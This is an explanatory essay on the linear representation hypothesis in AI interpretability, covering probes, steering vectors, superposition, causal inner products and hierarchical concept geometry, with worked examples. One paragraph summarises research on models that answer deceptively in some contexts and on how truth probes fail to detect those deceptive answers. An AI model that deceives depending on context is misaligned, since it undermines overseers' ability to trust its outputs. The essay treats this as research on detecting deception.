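# What "linearly represented" means in AI interpretability, and why the lack of an agreed definition matters

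## Activations, directions and the phrase "linearly represented"

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside trained neural networks. Researchers often report that a network "linearly represents" a concept, such as the sentiment of a film review, the latitude of a city, or the state of the board in a game of Othello. Roughly, they mean that the concept corresponds to a direction in the space of the network's internal numbers. The linear representation hypothesis is the general claim that networks represent concepts this way, and much current work on reading and altering the internals of language models relies on it. But "corresponds to a direction" can mean several exact things that do not all imply one another, and researchers have not agreed on which one they mean.

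### Activations as vectors

A neural network processes its input layer by layer, and each layer produces a list of numbers called an activation. A list of $d$ numbers is a vector, which can be pictured as an arrow from the origin to a point in $d$-dimensional space. A vector's direction is the way the arrow points, regardless of its length, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) have the same direction.

The dot product measures how far one vector extends along another. It multiplies matching entries and adds up the results:

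$$a \cdot v = a_1v_1 + a_2v_2 + \dots + a_dv_d$$

The vector $a = (3, 4)$ has length 5. Its dot product is 5 with (0.6, 0.8), a vector of length 1 that points the same way, and 0 with (−0.8, 0.6), which is at right angles to $a$. Dividing the dot product of two vectors by the product of their lengths gives the cosine of the angle between them, also called cosine similarity, which ranges from −1 to 1.

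Directions can describe a concept whether it is encoded by one entry of the list or by many. An older guess was that each entry, or neuron, stands for one concept. *Geometry of Distributed Representations* (Bau, 2024) calls this the local view and contrasts it with the distributed view, on which many neurons jointly encode each concept. Directions cover the local view too, because a single neuron is the direction with a 1 in one place and 0 everywhere else.

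### The residual stream and the final step

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), looks up a starting vector for each token, and then updates that vector layer by layer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the vector being updated the residual stream. It has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. Each layer takes a linear function of the residual stream as its input, applies nonlinear operations, and adds the result to the stream, so at any point the stream equals the starting vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far.

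The values of these entries depend on an arbitrary choice of axes. If we rotated the whole space and adjusted every matrix that touches it to match, the entries would change but the model would behave identically. This is one more reason to look for directions in the residual stream rather than meaningful single entries.

At the end the model has to turn its last vector, $x$, into a prediction of the next token. It holds an unembedding vector $u_y$ for every token $y$ in its vocabulary, and the score of a token is the dot product $x \cdot u_y$. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

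$$P(y) = \frac{e^{x \cdot u_y}}{\sum_{y'} e^{x \cdot u_{y'}}}$$

A token that scores 2 points above another comes out about 7.4 times as probable. And because the dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products, one can split any token's score into a contribution from each layer, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, do. (Real models also rescale the vector before each layer, and usually before this last step, which makes the bookkeeping messier.)

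The architecture makes every layer add its output to the residual stream, whatever the model has learned, so this addition is not evidence for the linear representation hypothesis. Features, the properties of the input that a model might represent, such as "the text is in French", need not add in the same way. For example, a layer might output one vector when the text is French and formal, and an unrelated vector when it is French and casual. The residual stream would still be the exact sum of the layers' outputs, but the model would have no single vector that it adds for French. Whether features add is an empirical question about what training has produced.

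### Probes, steering vectors and autoencoders

One experiment illustrates most of the tools that researchers use to look for such directions. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) gave LLaMA-2 models short statements like "The city of Paris is in France", some true and some false. They recorded the residual stream at the closing punctuation mark, where earlier tests had suggested they would find information about the whole statement.

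A linear probe is a weighted sum of the activation's entries plus a constant, $w \cdot a + b$. The researcher fits $w$ and $b$ on labelled statements, so that the result is positive for true ones and negative for false ones, and then tests the probe on other statements. A difference-in-means vector is the average activation on the true statements minus the average on the false ones, so it requires no fitting.

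The two methods often find different directions, for a reason Marks and Tegmark explain. In a made-up two-dimensional example, a true statement adds (1, 0) to the activation and a false one adds (−1, 0). Another feature, unrelated to truth, adds $s$ times (1, 1), where $s$ varies from statement to statement. The difference in means is (2, 0), which points along the direction that truth adds. That direction makes a poor probe because its reading shifts with $s$. The weights $w = (1, -1)$ cancel the other feature and give exactly 1 for every true statement and −1 for every false one. "The truth direction" could therefore mean either the direction that truth adds to the activation or the best direction for reading truth from it, and in this example the two are 45 degrees apart.

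A steering vector is a vector that a researcher adds to the activation while the model is running, to change the model's behavior. For example, a steering vector might switch the output from English to French while changing nothing else. Marks and Tegmark intervened along their probe directions and got models to treat false statements as true and true statements as false. The difference-in-means directions affected the output more than directions from other probes did, though they classified statements about as accurately.

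All of these methods begin with a concept the researcher has picked, whereas a sparse autoencoder begins without one. It is a second network that learns a long list of vectors and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them, each multiplied by some strength. People then look at the inputs on which each vector is active and guess what it stands for. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, describe the best-known case, a vector in Claude 3 Sonnet associated with the Golden Gate Bridge. Increasing its strength made the model more likely to write about the bridge.

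### From word vectors to a hypothesis

The intuition behind linear representation predates transformers. In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues studied word embeddings, tables that hold one learned vector per word. They found that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near the vector for "queen". The step from "man" to "woman" is about the same as the step from "king" to "queen", as if the space had a direction for gender.

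This famous example makes word embeddings look somewhat more regular than they are. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, point out that the standard code excludes the three input words from the possible answers. When they removed that rule, accuracy on the usual test set fell from 0.74 to 0.21, mostly because the word nearest to the result was the one the calculation had started from, as in "man is to king as woman is to king". A variant that multiplies similarities instead of adding them fell less, from 0.75 to 0.47. Accuracy also depends on the choice of test. Lee and colleagues cite GloVe, another set of word embeddings, which reached 75 per cent on one collection of analogies and under 30 per cent on a larger one. These spaces have some regularity, but part of the parallelogram's neatness comes from how people tested for it.

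The modern form of the idea comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They call a representation linear if "features correspond to directions in activation space". Each feature $f_i$ has its own vector $W_i$, and when several features are active with strengths $x_1, x_2, \dots$ the activation is

$$x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + \dots$$

The word "linear" applies only to this last step, from features to activation. A feature such as whether a text is in French is surely a complicated function of the text's letters. Elhage and colleagues add that whether a representation counts as linear depends on what one takes the features to be.

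They had reasons to expect networks to work this way. A neuron starts by taking a dot product of its input with its weights, so the next layer can read a feature that lies along a direction in one step, while reading a feature stored in a more complicated way would take several. A neuron that matches a template also naturally gives a larger output when the match is better, and that output is already a strength along a direction. These arguments about what is easy for a network to compute make linear representations likely but don't rule out others, and Elhage and colleagues themselves say that nonlinear ones can be constructed.

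A space of $d$ dimensions has only $d$ directions at right angles to one another, and a language model presumably needs many more features than that. The proposed solution is superposition, in which the network gives features directions that are only close to right angles. The number of such directions grows exponentially with $d$. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a tiny network trained to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active nearly all the time, the network kept only the two most important ones, at right angles. When each feature was absent from 80 per cent of inputs, it kept four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

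The pentagon shows how crowding makes features interfere with each other. If one feature is active with strength 1, the dot product with its own direction is 1. With the two neighbouring directions it is 0.31, and with the remaining two it is −0.81. The network's last step subtracts a constant and sets negative numbers to zero, which can remove these false readings. But if two features that are not neighbours are active together, each with strength 1, the reading for each is only 0.19, while the reading for the inactive feature between them is 0.62, the highest of the five. The scheme is still worthwhile because such collisions are rare. If each feature is independently absent 90 per cent of the time, any given pair is active together on one input in a hundred.

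The 2022 paper also gave the field a name for the idea. Lee and colleagues searched Google Scholar in December 2025 for papers that use the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" and found 2 from 2022, 11 from 2023, 149 from 2024 and 447 from 2025. Three earlier uses, the oldest from 1976, concern other topics, such as whether people picture numbers along a line. Lee and colleagues credit *Toy Models of Superposition* with setting off the rise, though interpretability as a whole was probably also growing fast in those years.

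The phrase became more common without researchers coming to agree on what it meant. In the talk *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, Veitch (2023) described the hypothesis as "widely believed folk wisdom" and recalled setting out to learn whether it was true, then switching to the question of what it meant. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah, who had co-written the 2022 definition, called it confusing because it conflated two claims.

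### "The model linearly represents truth"

Marks and Tegmark conclude that large enough language models "linearly represent the truth or falsehood of factual statements". Shorten that to "the model linearly represents truth", as people do in conversation and in abstracts, and a careful reader could take it to assert any of these:

- Some linear probe can tell true statements from false ones, at one layer, on the sort of statement that the researchers tested.
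- One and the same probe works on other sorts of statement as well. This is a good deal more to ask. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes fitted on simple facts were nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards, yet in layers 4 to 10 they sorted the negated versions of those facts almost exactly backwards. The problem went away in the middle layers.
- Changing a statement from false to true, and changing nothing else, moves the activation by about the same vector every time, as with "king" and "queen".
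- There is a vector that one can add to make the model treat false statements as true.
- The model itself uses the direction in working out its answers.
- The activation is a sum, and truth has a term of its own in that sum, which keeps its direction whatever else is going on and grows or shrinks with some strength.
- Truth takes up one dimension of the space and no more.

In a talk, Veitch picks out three of these: the shared step between word pairs, the probe and the steering vector. Veitch notes that they have no obvious connection, and Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Veitch gave each an exact form. Results for probing and steering can also differ. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes fitted on several kinds of truth and lying together did well on all of them, so some directions are general, but that directions specific to one domain worked better for steering.

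The word "truth" needs as much care as "linearly", because a model might represent how probable a text is rather than whether it is true. For plain statements about cities, Marks and Tegmark found a correlation of 0.85 between a statement's truth and the probability that their largest model gave it. For the same statements with "not" added, the correlation was −0.63, because the model still rates "France" as the most likely country after "The city of Paris is not in". This difference let them check that their probes were picking up more than probability.

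A probe may also track the answer the context calls for, whether or not it is true. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) studies models that answer truthfully in some contexts and deceptively in others. In the truthful contexts, the true answer is always the answer the context calls for, so a probe fitted only on those contexts has no labels that distinguish the two. At the final layer, such probes scored near zero as truth detectors on deceptive answers, where guessing would score 0.5. Probes fitted on both kinds of context scored a perfect 1.000 at the same layer, which the paper describes as "a claim about decodability, not about belief or use".

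## A shared direction, a linear measurement and a steering vector

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2024) gives exact definitions for three of the readings in that list, at least for the last layer of a language model. It calls the shared step between word pairs the subspace notion, the linear probe the measurement notion, and the steering vector the intervention notion. The intervention notion also requires that the steering vector change the concept without changing other concepts.

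They then defined two versions of the subspace notion, one for words and one for contexts, and proved that the word version can be used to measure a concept and the context version to intervene on it. The two versions usually give different directions, so a direction that works well for reading a concept may not work well for changing it.

### Concepts as things one can change separately

Park, Choe and Veitch define a concept as any factor that one can vary in isolation. Output language is a concept because a model's output can switch from English to French and keep its meaning. Formally, a concept is a hidden variable that the context influences and that in turn influences the next word. Veitch adds in the talk that a concept only has to be something people can describe and vary, and need not have any special status inside the model.

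The theory covers concepts with two values in a fixed order, so male⇒female and female⇒male have opposite signs. It also assumes that the output word determines the concept's value, as "king" determines the value male. One can then specify a concept by listing its counterfactual pairs, such as (man, woman) and (king, queen).

Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values makes sense. Gender and the choice between English and French are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist. English⇒French and English⇒Russian are not, because a word can't be both French and Russian. A steering vector only has to leave unchanged the concepts that are separable from its own, so a vector for French must not change gender but may change English⇒Russian.

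### From word pairs to a measurement

The word version concerns the unembedding vectors. A vector $m_W$ is an unembedding representation of the concept $W$ if every counterfactual pair of words $(y_0, y_1)$ satisfies

$$u_{y_1} - u_{y_0} = \alpha\, m_W, \qquad \alpha > 0$$

The number $\alpha$ may differ from pair to pair, but the direction may not. "Measuring direction" is a handier name for $m_W$, for the following reason. Suppose the next word is going to be either "king" or "queen". Both probabilities have the same softmax denominator, which cancels when we divide one by the other:

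$$\log\frac{P(\text{queen})}{P(\text{king})} = x \cdot u_{\text{queen}} - x \cdot u_{\text{king}} = \alpha\, x \cdot m_W$$

The left side is the log-odds of a female word, and the right side is a linear function of the final activation $x$, so a linear probe with weights $m_W$ measures the concept. This is their Theorem 2.2 and its proof.

The first equality follows from softmax alone, so it holds for any two tokens, even unrelated ones like "king" and "teapot". The only empirical claim is in the definition, which requires the direction to be the same for every pair.

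A probe fitted on ordinary text can differ from $m_W$. If the French texts in the sample were mostly about men, a probe for French would also respond somewhat to maleness. The measuring direction $m_W$ would not, because its word pairs differ only in language. Park, Choe and Veitch suggest regarding $m_W$ as an ideal probe.

### From contexts to a steering vector

The context version concerns activations. Consider "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,". The second makes a female next word more likely. Ideally, it changes nothing else: once we know the gender of the next word, the probabilities of its being French, or capitalised, are the same after either context. In symbols, with $x_0$ and $x_1$ for the two activations, the conditions are

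$$P(W{=}1 \mid x_1) > P(W{=}1 \mid x_0), \qquad P(Z \mid W, x_1) = P(Z \mid W, x_0)$$

for every concept $Z$ that is causally separable from $W$. A vector $s_W$ is an embedding representation of $W$ if $x_1 - x_0$ is a positive multiple of $s_W$ for all pairs of contexts that meet these conditions. It gives the steering direction.

The formula for log-odds links the two versions. Moving from $x_0$ to $x_1$ changes the log-odds of $W$ by a positive multiple of $(x_1 - x_0) \cdot m_W$ and those of $Z$ by a positive multiple of $(x_1 - x_0) \cdot m_Z$. The conditions therefore come down to

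$$s_W \cdot m_W > 0, \qquad s_W \cdot m_Z = 0$$

Given enough separable concepts for their measuring directions, together with $m_W$, to span the whole space, these requirements determine $s_W$ up to its length.

Intervention follows in one line. If we add $c$ times $s_W$ to the activation, the log-odds of "queen" over "king" become

$$\alpha\,(x + c\,s_W) \cdot m_W = \alpha\, x \cdot m_W + c\,\alpha\, s_W \cdot m_W$$

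which rises steadily with $c$. For "roi" over "king", which differ in language, the extra term contains $s_W \cdot m_Z$ and is zero. This is Theorem 2.5.

### A vocabulary of four words

A made-up model with two dimensions and four words shows the difference between the two directions. In it, "king" has the unembedding vector (0, 0), "queen" (1, 0), "roi" (1, 1) and "reine" (2, 1). Both gender pairs differ by (1, 0) and both language pairs by (1, 1), so (1, 0) is the measuring direction for gender and (1, 1) is the one for language.

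The steering direction for gender must have a positive dot product with (1, 0) and a dot product of zero with (1, 1), so only (1, −1) and its positive multiples qualify. By the same reasoning, the steering direction for language is (0, 1). The table shows the word probabilities after adding various vectors to the activation (0, 0), where all four words are equally likely.

| Vector added | Probability of a female word | Probability of a French word |
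|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| (1, 0), measures gender | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| (1, −1), steers gender | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| (1, 1), measures language | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| (0, 1), steers language | 0.50 | 0.73 |

The direction that measures gender perfectly is a bad steering vector, because adding it shifts language as much as gender. The truth example in the previous section used the same two directions in swapped roles, with (1, 0) as the direction added for truth and (1, −1) as the best direction for measuring it.

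### Why angles need a further choice

Measuring directions come from word vectors and steering directions from activations, and so far only dot products between the two kinds have mattered. But researchers often compare directions of the same kind, for example by computing the cosine similarity between two probe directions to see whether two concepts are related. The training objective doesn't guarantee that this similarity is meaningful.

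To see why, take any invertible matrix $A$ and any constant vector $b$. Replace every unembedding vector $u_y$ by $Au_y + b$ and every final activation $x$ by $A^{-\top}x$, where $A^{-\top}$ is the inverse of $A$, transposed. The new scores are

$$(A^{-\top}x) \cdot (Au_y + b) = x \cdot u_y + (A^{-\top}x) \cdot b$$

The last term is the same for every token, so softmax cancels it and the predictions don't change. The training objective depends on these vectors only through the predictions, so its value is the same for the original and altered vectors. But $A$ can change angles, because it can stretch and shear the space as well as rotate it. In the four-word model, the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (0, 1) leaves (1, 0) unchanged and moves (1, 1) to (0, 1). The measuring directions for gender and language, which were 45 degrees apart, are now at right angles, although the model's predictions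 are the same.

Dot products between a steering direction and a measuring direction survive the change, so both theorems are safe. The cosine between two probes isn't, unless one has some further reason for choosing a particular inner product. An inner product amounts to a matrix $M$, symmetric and such that every nonzero vector gets a positive length, with the rule

$$\langle v, w \rangle = v^\top M w$$

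The ordinary dot product is the case where $M$ is the identity matrix. Park, Choe and Veitch propose choosing $M$ so that causally separable concepts come out at right angles, $\langle m_W, m_Z \rangle = 0$. They call this a causal inner product. In the four-word model, if we also want both measuring directions to have length 1, it is

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying $M$ by the measuring direction for gender, (1, 0), gives the steering direction for gender, (1, −1). For language, multiplying $M$ by (1, 1) gives (0, 1). More generally, if separable concepts are at right angles under $M$, then $Mm_W$ has a dot product of zero with every separable $m_Z$ and a positive one with $m_W$. Those are exactly the conditions on a steering direction, so $s_W = Mm_W$, up to length. With the right $M$, we can therefore compute a steering vector from word pairs alone.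 We can also make the measuring and steering directions coincide by changing coordinates with a matrix $A$ that satisfies $A^\top A = M$, such as the shearing matrix above.

The right-angle requirement still leaves a choice, because it does not set the relative lengths of the measuring directions. Park, Choe and Veitch say they have no principle for settling this, and take the simplest option. They also need a way to find $M$ without a complete list of a model's concepts, which nobody has. They assume that for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, its value on one concept tells us nothing about its value on a separable one. Knowing that a random word is French, for example, tells us little about whether it refers to a man. (In running text, it might.) On that assumption, they can use

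$$M = \mathrm{Cov}(u)^{-1}$$

the inverse of the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, which records how their entries vary together across the vocabulary. Working with this $M$ is equivalent to whitening, that is, rescaling the space until the vocabulary spreads equally in every direction. For the four words above, the formula gives 4 times the matrix $M$, so the angles are right. It succeeds there because the four words combine the two genders and the two languages evenly.

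### Tests on LLaMA-2

Park, Choe and Veitch tested these ideas on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, whose vectors have 4,096 entries. They used 27 concepts, including verb forms (accept, accepts), plurals, country⇒capital, male⇒female, four pairs of languages, and frequent⇒infrequent (bad, terrible). The number of word pairs ranged from 4 for pronoun⇒possessive to 63 for plurals.

To check whether pairs share a direction, they left out one pair at a time, averaged the differences of the remaining pairs, and measured how far the left-out difference extended along that average. They compared the results with 100,000 random word pairs. For 26 of the 27 concepts, the real pairs lined up much better than the random ones. The exception was thing⇒part, with pairs like (bus, seats).

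This is good evidence of shared directions, but the definition requires parallel vectors, and lining up better than random pairs is a much weaker property. Some of the lists also fit the idea of a counterfactual pair only loosely. The concept thing⇒color passed with pairs like (ant, black), but an ant and the colour black differ in far more than one respect. My guess is that it passed because the second words are all colour words and so have similar vectors, whereas words for parts have little in common.

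They computed the causal inner product between every two of the 27 measuring directions. Most were near zero, and the exceptions made sense. Verb forms overlapped with one another, and so did language pairs. Capitalisation overlapped with every language pair except French⇒Spanish, perhaps because French and Spanish capitalise alike while German capitalises all nouns. The ordinary dot product also worked surprisingly well on LLaMA-2, although with it frequent⇒infrequent overlapped with many concepts that should be separable. On Gemma-2B, the causal inner product still showed a meaningful pattern, but the dot product did not. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) similarly reports that a sparse autoencoder trained on unembedding vectors found no coherent features without whitening.

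For measurement, they applied the French⇒Spanish direction, computed from word pairs, to a few hundred passages from French and Spanish Wikipedia. That direction separated the two languages, but the male⇒female direction did not.

For intervention, they multiplied measuring directions by $M$ and added the results to the final activation on 15 prompts that call for the word "king". Adding the male⇒female vector raised the log-odds of "queen" over "king" and left those of "King" over "king" about where they were. The vector for capitalisation did the reverse, and the one for French⇒Spanish did neither. This is less independent of the inner-product results than it looks. At the last layer, adding $cMm_W$ changes the log-odds for a pair that differs in $Z$ by

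$$c\,\alpha\, \langle m_W, m_Z \rangle$$

whatever the prompt. Apart from noise in individual word pairs, an unchanged off-target concept is therefore the same finding as an inner product near zero.

Across the whole vocabulary, the most likely word after "Long live the" changed from "king" to "queen" as the added vector grew, and "lady" and "woman" also climbed into the top five. After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", the top token went from "king" to "her" and then to "woman". The token "her" was already in the top five before steering, presumably as the start of "hereditary", and the vector seems to have promoted it because it is also a pronoun.

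### Words outside the pairs

Theorem 2.5 guarantees that an intervention won't change the odds between words that differ in a separable concept, but many words don't belong to such a pair. After "He is my", a gender intervention should move probability from "father" to "mother" without changing the probability of "friend", but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, take up this problem, starting from a fitted probe $\beta$ instead of word pairs. They call the usual practice of adding $\beta$ to the activation a "type mismatch", since a probe is something that reads activations and is not itself an activation. Their alternative, dual steering, first converts the activation into the average unembedding vector under the model's own predictions:

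$$\phi(x) = \sum_y P(y \mid x)\, u_y$$

Dual steering adds a multiple of $\beta$ to $\phi(x)$ and converts the result back into an activation. Among all activations that give the probe a particular value, this one provably keeps the predictions closest to the original ones, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If the predictions split cleanly into a part for the concept and a part for everything else, dual steering changes the second part as little as possible.

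One experiment on Gemma-3-4B steered the prediction after "to build and" towards third-person verbs. Plain addition sent much of the probability to the unrelated token "to" along the way, while dual steering moved it directly from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates".

For a small step, dual steering adds approximately $\mathrm{Cov}(u \mid x)^{-1}\beta$, where the covariance weights each word by the probability the model currently assigns to it. The causal inner product uses the same formula but weights all words equally. Because the model's probabilities change with the context, the best vector to add generally does too, even for a fixed probe, so a single steering vector for a concept is at best a good approximation.

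### Which concepts the theorems cover

The proofs use the softmax step directly, so they apply only to the final activation and don't support claims about middle layers. They also show only what follows if a concept has an exact measuring or steering direction, not that any concept has one.

The concept must also be a property of the next word. Gender and language fit this requirement well, but the truth that Marks and Tegmark probed is a property of a statement the model has already read. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues point out in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that it is unclear how to define truthfulness or sycophancy by pairs of single tokens. Lee and colleagues make the same point about the Golden Gate Bridge, which has no natural opposite.

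Even where pairs exist, they can be hard to use. LLaMA-2 splits "princess" into two tokens, so the word has no unembedding vector of its own, and the token for the French word "est" is also the first token of "estuary". A pair can illustrate more than one concept, too. Golechha and colleagues observe that "king" and "queen" differ in first letter and in playing-card rank as well as in gender. Adding (man, woman) to the list rules out both of those other readings, but in general someone has to judge whether the pairs have only one difference in common.

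### Categories and hierarchies

A follow-up, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024), drops the need for opposites and considers features such as "is an animal". It uses the whitened coordinates, where measuring and steering directions coincide, and sets a stricter requirement for a steering vector. Adding the vector for "animal" must make animal words more likely without changing the relative odds of concepts within the category, such as mammal against bird.

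If adding the "animal" vector leaves the odds of "dog" against "cat" unchanged, then "dog" and "cat" must have the same dot product with it. A vector that represents "animal" exactly therefore has the same dot product with every animal word and, with a suitable choice of origin, a dot product of zero with every other word. The size of the dot product with animal words sets a natural length for the vector, so the feature has a length as well as a direction. The vectors for "mammal", "bird", "reptile" and "fish" are then the corners of a solid shape, called a polytope, that represents the choice among them.

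The lengths also make it possible to say how a category relates to its members. If $\ell_{\text{animal}}$ and $\ell_{\text{mammal}}$ are the two vectors, the theory predicts

$$\ell_{\text{animal}} \cdot (\ell_{\text{mammal}} - \ell_{\text{animal}}) = 0$$

In two dimensions, the vector for "animal" could be (1, 0) and the vector for "mammal" (1, 1). Subtracting "animal" from "mammal" gives (0, 1), which is at right angles to "animal", but "animal" and "mammal" are only 45 degrees apart.

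Park and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2B with 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. They estimated each noun category's vector from 70 per cent of its words. Readings for the remaining words were near the predicted value, while those for random words were near zero. When they assigned the unembedding vectors to words at random, readings for the remaining words also fell to near zero.

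Adding the vector for plant⇒animal raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by an average of 5.1 and changed the log-odds of reptile words over mammal words by an average of only −0.06. But the standard deviation of the second change was 1.2, so the odds for many individual word pairs changed by a factor of three or more.

### Is everything at right angles anyway?

Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are usually close to perpendicular. The cosine between them in $n$ dimensions has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is about 0.02 for the 2,048 dimensions of Gemma-2B. Golechha and colleagues object that whitening makes the problem worse, because it brings the words' vectors as close to perpendicular as it can. With as many dimensions as tokens, it could make them all exactly perpendicular, and the predicted pattern would then hold for any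 hierarchy, even a made-up one.

In their example, the tokens a, b and c are "bleggs", and a alone is a "lant". Suppose the tokens' vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, and let a category's vector be the average of its tokens' vectors. (They use sums, for which the arithmetic doesn't quite work.) The dot product of the "blegg" vector with itself is then 1/3, and so is its dot product with the "lant" vector. The difference between the two vectors is therefore exactly at right angles to the "blegg" vector, even though neither word means anything.

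Real models have more tokens than dimensions, so the effect is only approximate in them. To test its extent, Golechha and colleagues ran the original code on emotion words, on categories of unrelated objects, and on random vectors in place of the trained ones. All three produced similar right angles and polytopes. Joy and sadness looked perpendicular, though one might expect opposites to point in opposite directions.

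Kiho Park replied that no vector for joy had been estimated for the joy and sadness plot. When both vectors were estimated, their cosine was 0.22, about ten times the chance level. Park agreed that the original experiments lacked baselines, and the revised paper added several.

One baseline replaced each category's parent with a random category, and the cosine moved far from zero. Lee and colleagues consider this contrast largely trivial, and they have a point, because if $r$ is a random vector roughly perpendicular to the child's vector $c$, then $(c - r) \cdot r$ is about $-|r|^2$, which is negative. But the same arithmetic counts against their objection, because the prediction requires the child's vector to contain the parent's whole vector, and two unrelated vectors in a high-dimensional space almost never satisfy that.

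The more serious alternative explanation is that the categories share words, since every mammal word is also an animal word. When Park and colleagues shuffled the vectors among words but kept the categories nested, the right angles remained. They then reduced the overlap by estimating each category from an independently chosen 70 per cent of its words. The right angles remained for the real vectors but disappeared for the shuffled ones. So the pattern depends on meaning, or at least on something that words with related meanings share.

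This geometry may have quite a simple explanation. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, built vectors from a formula in which words appear together less often the further apart they are in WordNet. The formula includes nothing about steering or what a model needs to compute, yet its vectors still produced nearly right angles between parents and what their children add. On this account, the geometry is real but is weak evidence that a model has a special mechanism for handling hierarchies.

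*When Language Representations Interact* (2026) also retests the causal inner product, using 28 pairs of languages in three models, and finds most pairs nearly separable. It notes that whitening in high dimensions can produce this result on its own, but the departures from right angles follow linguistic similarity, which chance would not explain.

The many inner products near zero in the original LLaMA-2 results therefore show little about how the model organises its concepts, and the overlaps among related concepts are more informative. The finding that word pairs share a direction is unaffected, because unrelated differences are less likely to line up by accident in high dimensions. The steering vectors also remain useful, since a gender vector that leaves capitalisation unchanged does so even if whitening is the reason.

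## Stored as a sum versus readable by a linear probe

Elhage and colleagues argued that when an activation is a sum of feature vectors, the next layer can read each feature in one step, and they called such features "linearly accessible". Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, show that storing features as a sum does not guarantee that they can be read this way. They split the linear representation hypothesis into a claim about how a model stores features and a claim about how a probe can read them, and prove that reading features can require many more dimensions than storing them. Their theorems apply to any layer, whereas the theorems about word pairs hold only at the last layer.

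The storage claim, linear representation, is the weighted sum from the 2022 definition. For $m$ features with values $z_1, \dots, z_m$ and representation vectors $a_1, \dots, a_m$, the activation is

$$f = z_1a_1 + z_2a_2 + \dots + z_ma_m = Az$$

where $A$ is the matrix whose columns are the representation vectors. The reading claim is linear accessibility. Each feature has a probe vector $b_i$ such that

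$$|\,b_i \cdot f - z_i\,| < \varepsilon$$

on every text in some stated set. These probes are plain dot products, without the added constant that probes usually have.

### Three features in a plane

A small case shows how the first claim can hold without the second. Take three vectors of length 1 in the plane, 120 degrees apart:

$$a_1 = (1, 0), \quad a_2 = \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \quad a_3 = \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

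Exactly one feature is on at a time, with value 1, so the activation is always one of these three vectors. We can recover the features by taking the dot product of the activation with each vector, which gives 1 for the active feature and −1/2 for the other two. Applying ReLU, a function that sets negative numbers to zero, then leaves exactly 1, 0 and 0. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out that this works at any strength, because a feature with value $t$ gives $t$ and two negative numbers.

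A linear probe can't do this, because the three vectors sum to zero. Whatever $b$ we choose,

$$b \cdot a_1 + b \cdot a_2 + b \cdot a_3 = 0$$

A perfect probe for the first feature would give 1, 0 and 0, which add to 1. The three errors must therefore add to −1, so at least one is 1/3 or more in size. The best choice is $b = (2/3, 0)$, which gives 2/3, −1/3 and −1/3.

If we allow the probe a constant, it can recover all three values exactly. If some inputs have no feature on, the lowest possible error with a constant is 1/6. If features can take the value −1 as well as 1, the constant no longer helps, and the lowest possible error is 1/3 again. If we only want to know whether the feature is on, the probe $(2/3, 0)$ works even without a constant, because any threshold between −1/3 and 2/3 sorts the inputs correctly.

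Shi and colleagues give an even smaller example, in which a constant isn't enough to recover the values. Two features share one dimension, and the activation is $z_1 - z_2$. Each feature is on with probability $p$, independently of the other. The two features contribute equally to the activation's variation, so the best linear probe explains only half the variance of either, however rare they are. Applying ReLU to the activation gives an estimate of the first feature, and applying it to the activation's negative gives an estimate of the second. Each estimate explains a fraction $1 - p/(1-p)$ of its feature's variance, or 99 per cent when $p$ is 1 per cent. A poor score from a linear probe therefore doesn't prove that the feature is missing. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) uses the term linear superposition when some linear decoder recovers the feature well enough, and non-linear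 superposition when only non-linear decoders do.

Even a non-linear decoder cannot tell whether all three features in the plane are on or none is, because the activation is zero in both cases.

There was already a hint of this gap in the 2022 experiments. Elhage and colleagues trained one network with a ReLU at the end and another without it. The network without the ReLU stored only as many features as it had dimensions, however sparse the features were. Superposition appeared only in the network with the ReLU, which allowed features to be recovered non-linearly.

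### Interference and the number of dimensions

Applying a probe to a sum of features gives

$$b_i \cdot f = z_i\,(b_i \cdot a_i) + \sum_{j \neq i} z_j\,(b_i \cdot a_j)$$

The first term is the signal, and the rest is interference, the amount that other active features add to or subtract from the reading. Interference depends on how many features are active at once, so the theorems assume that inputs are $k$-sparse, meaning that at most $k$ of the $m$ features are nonzero. For example, a text might be about one city and in one language, while millions of other features are absent.

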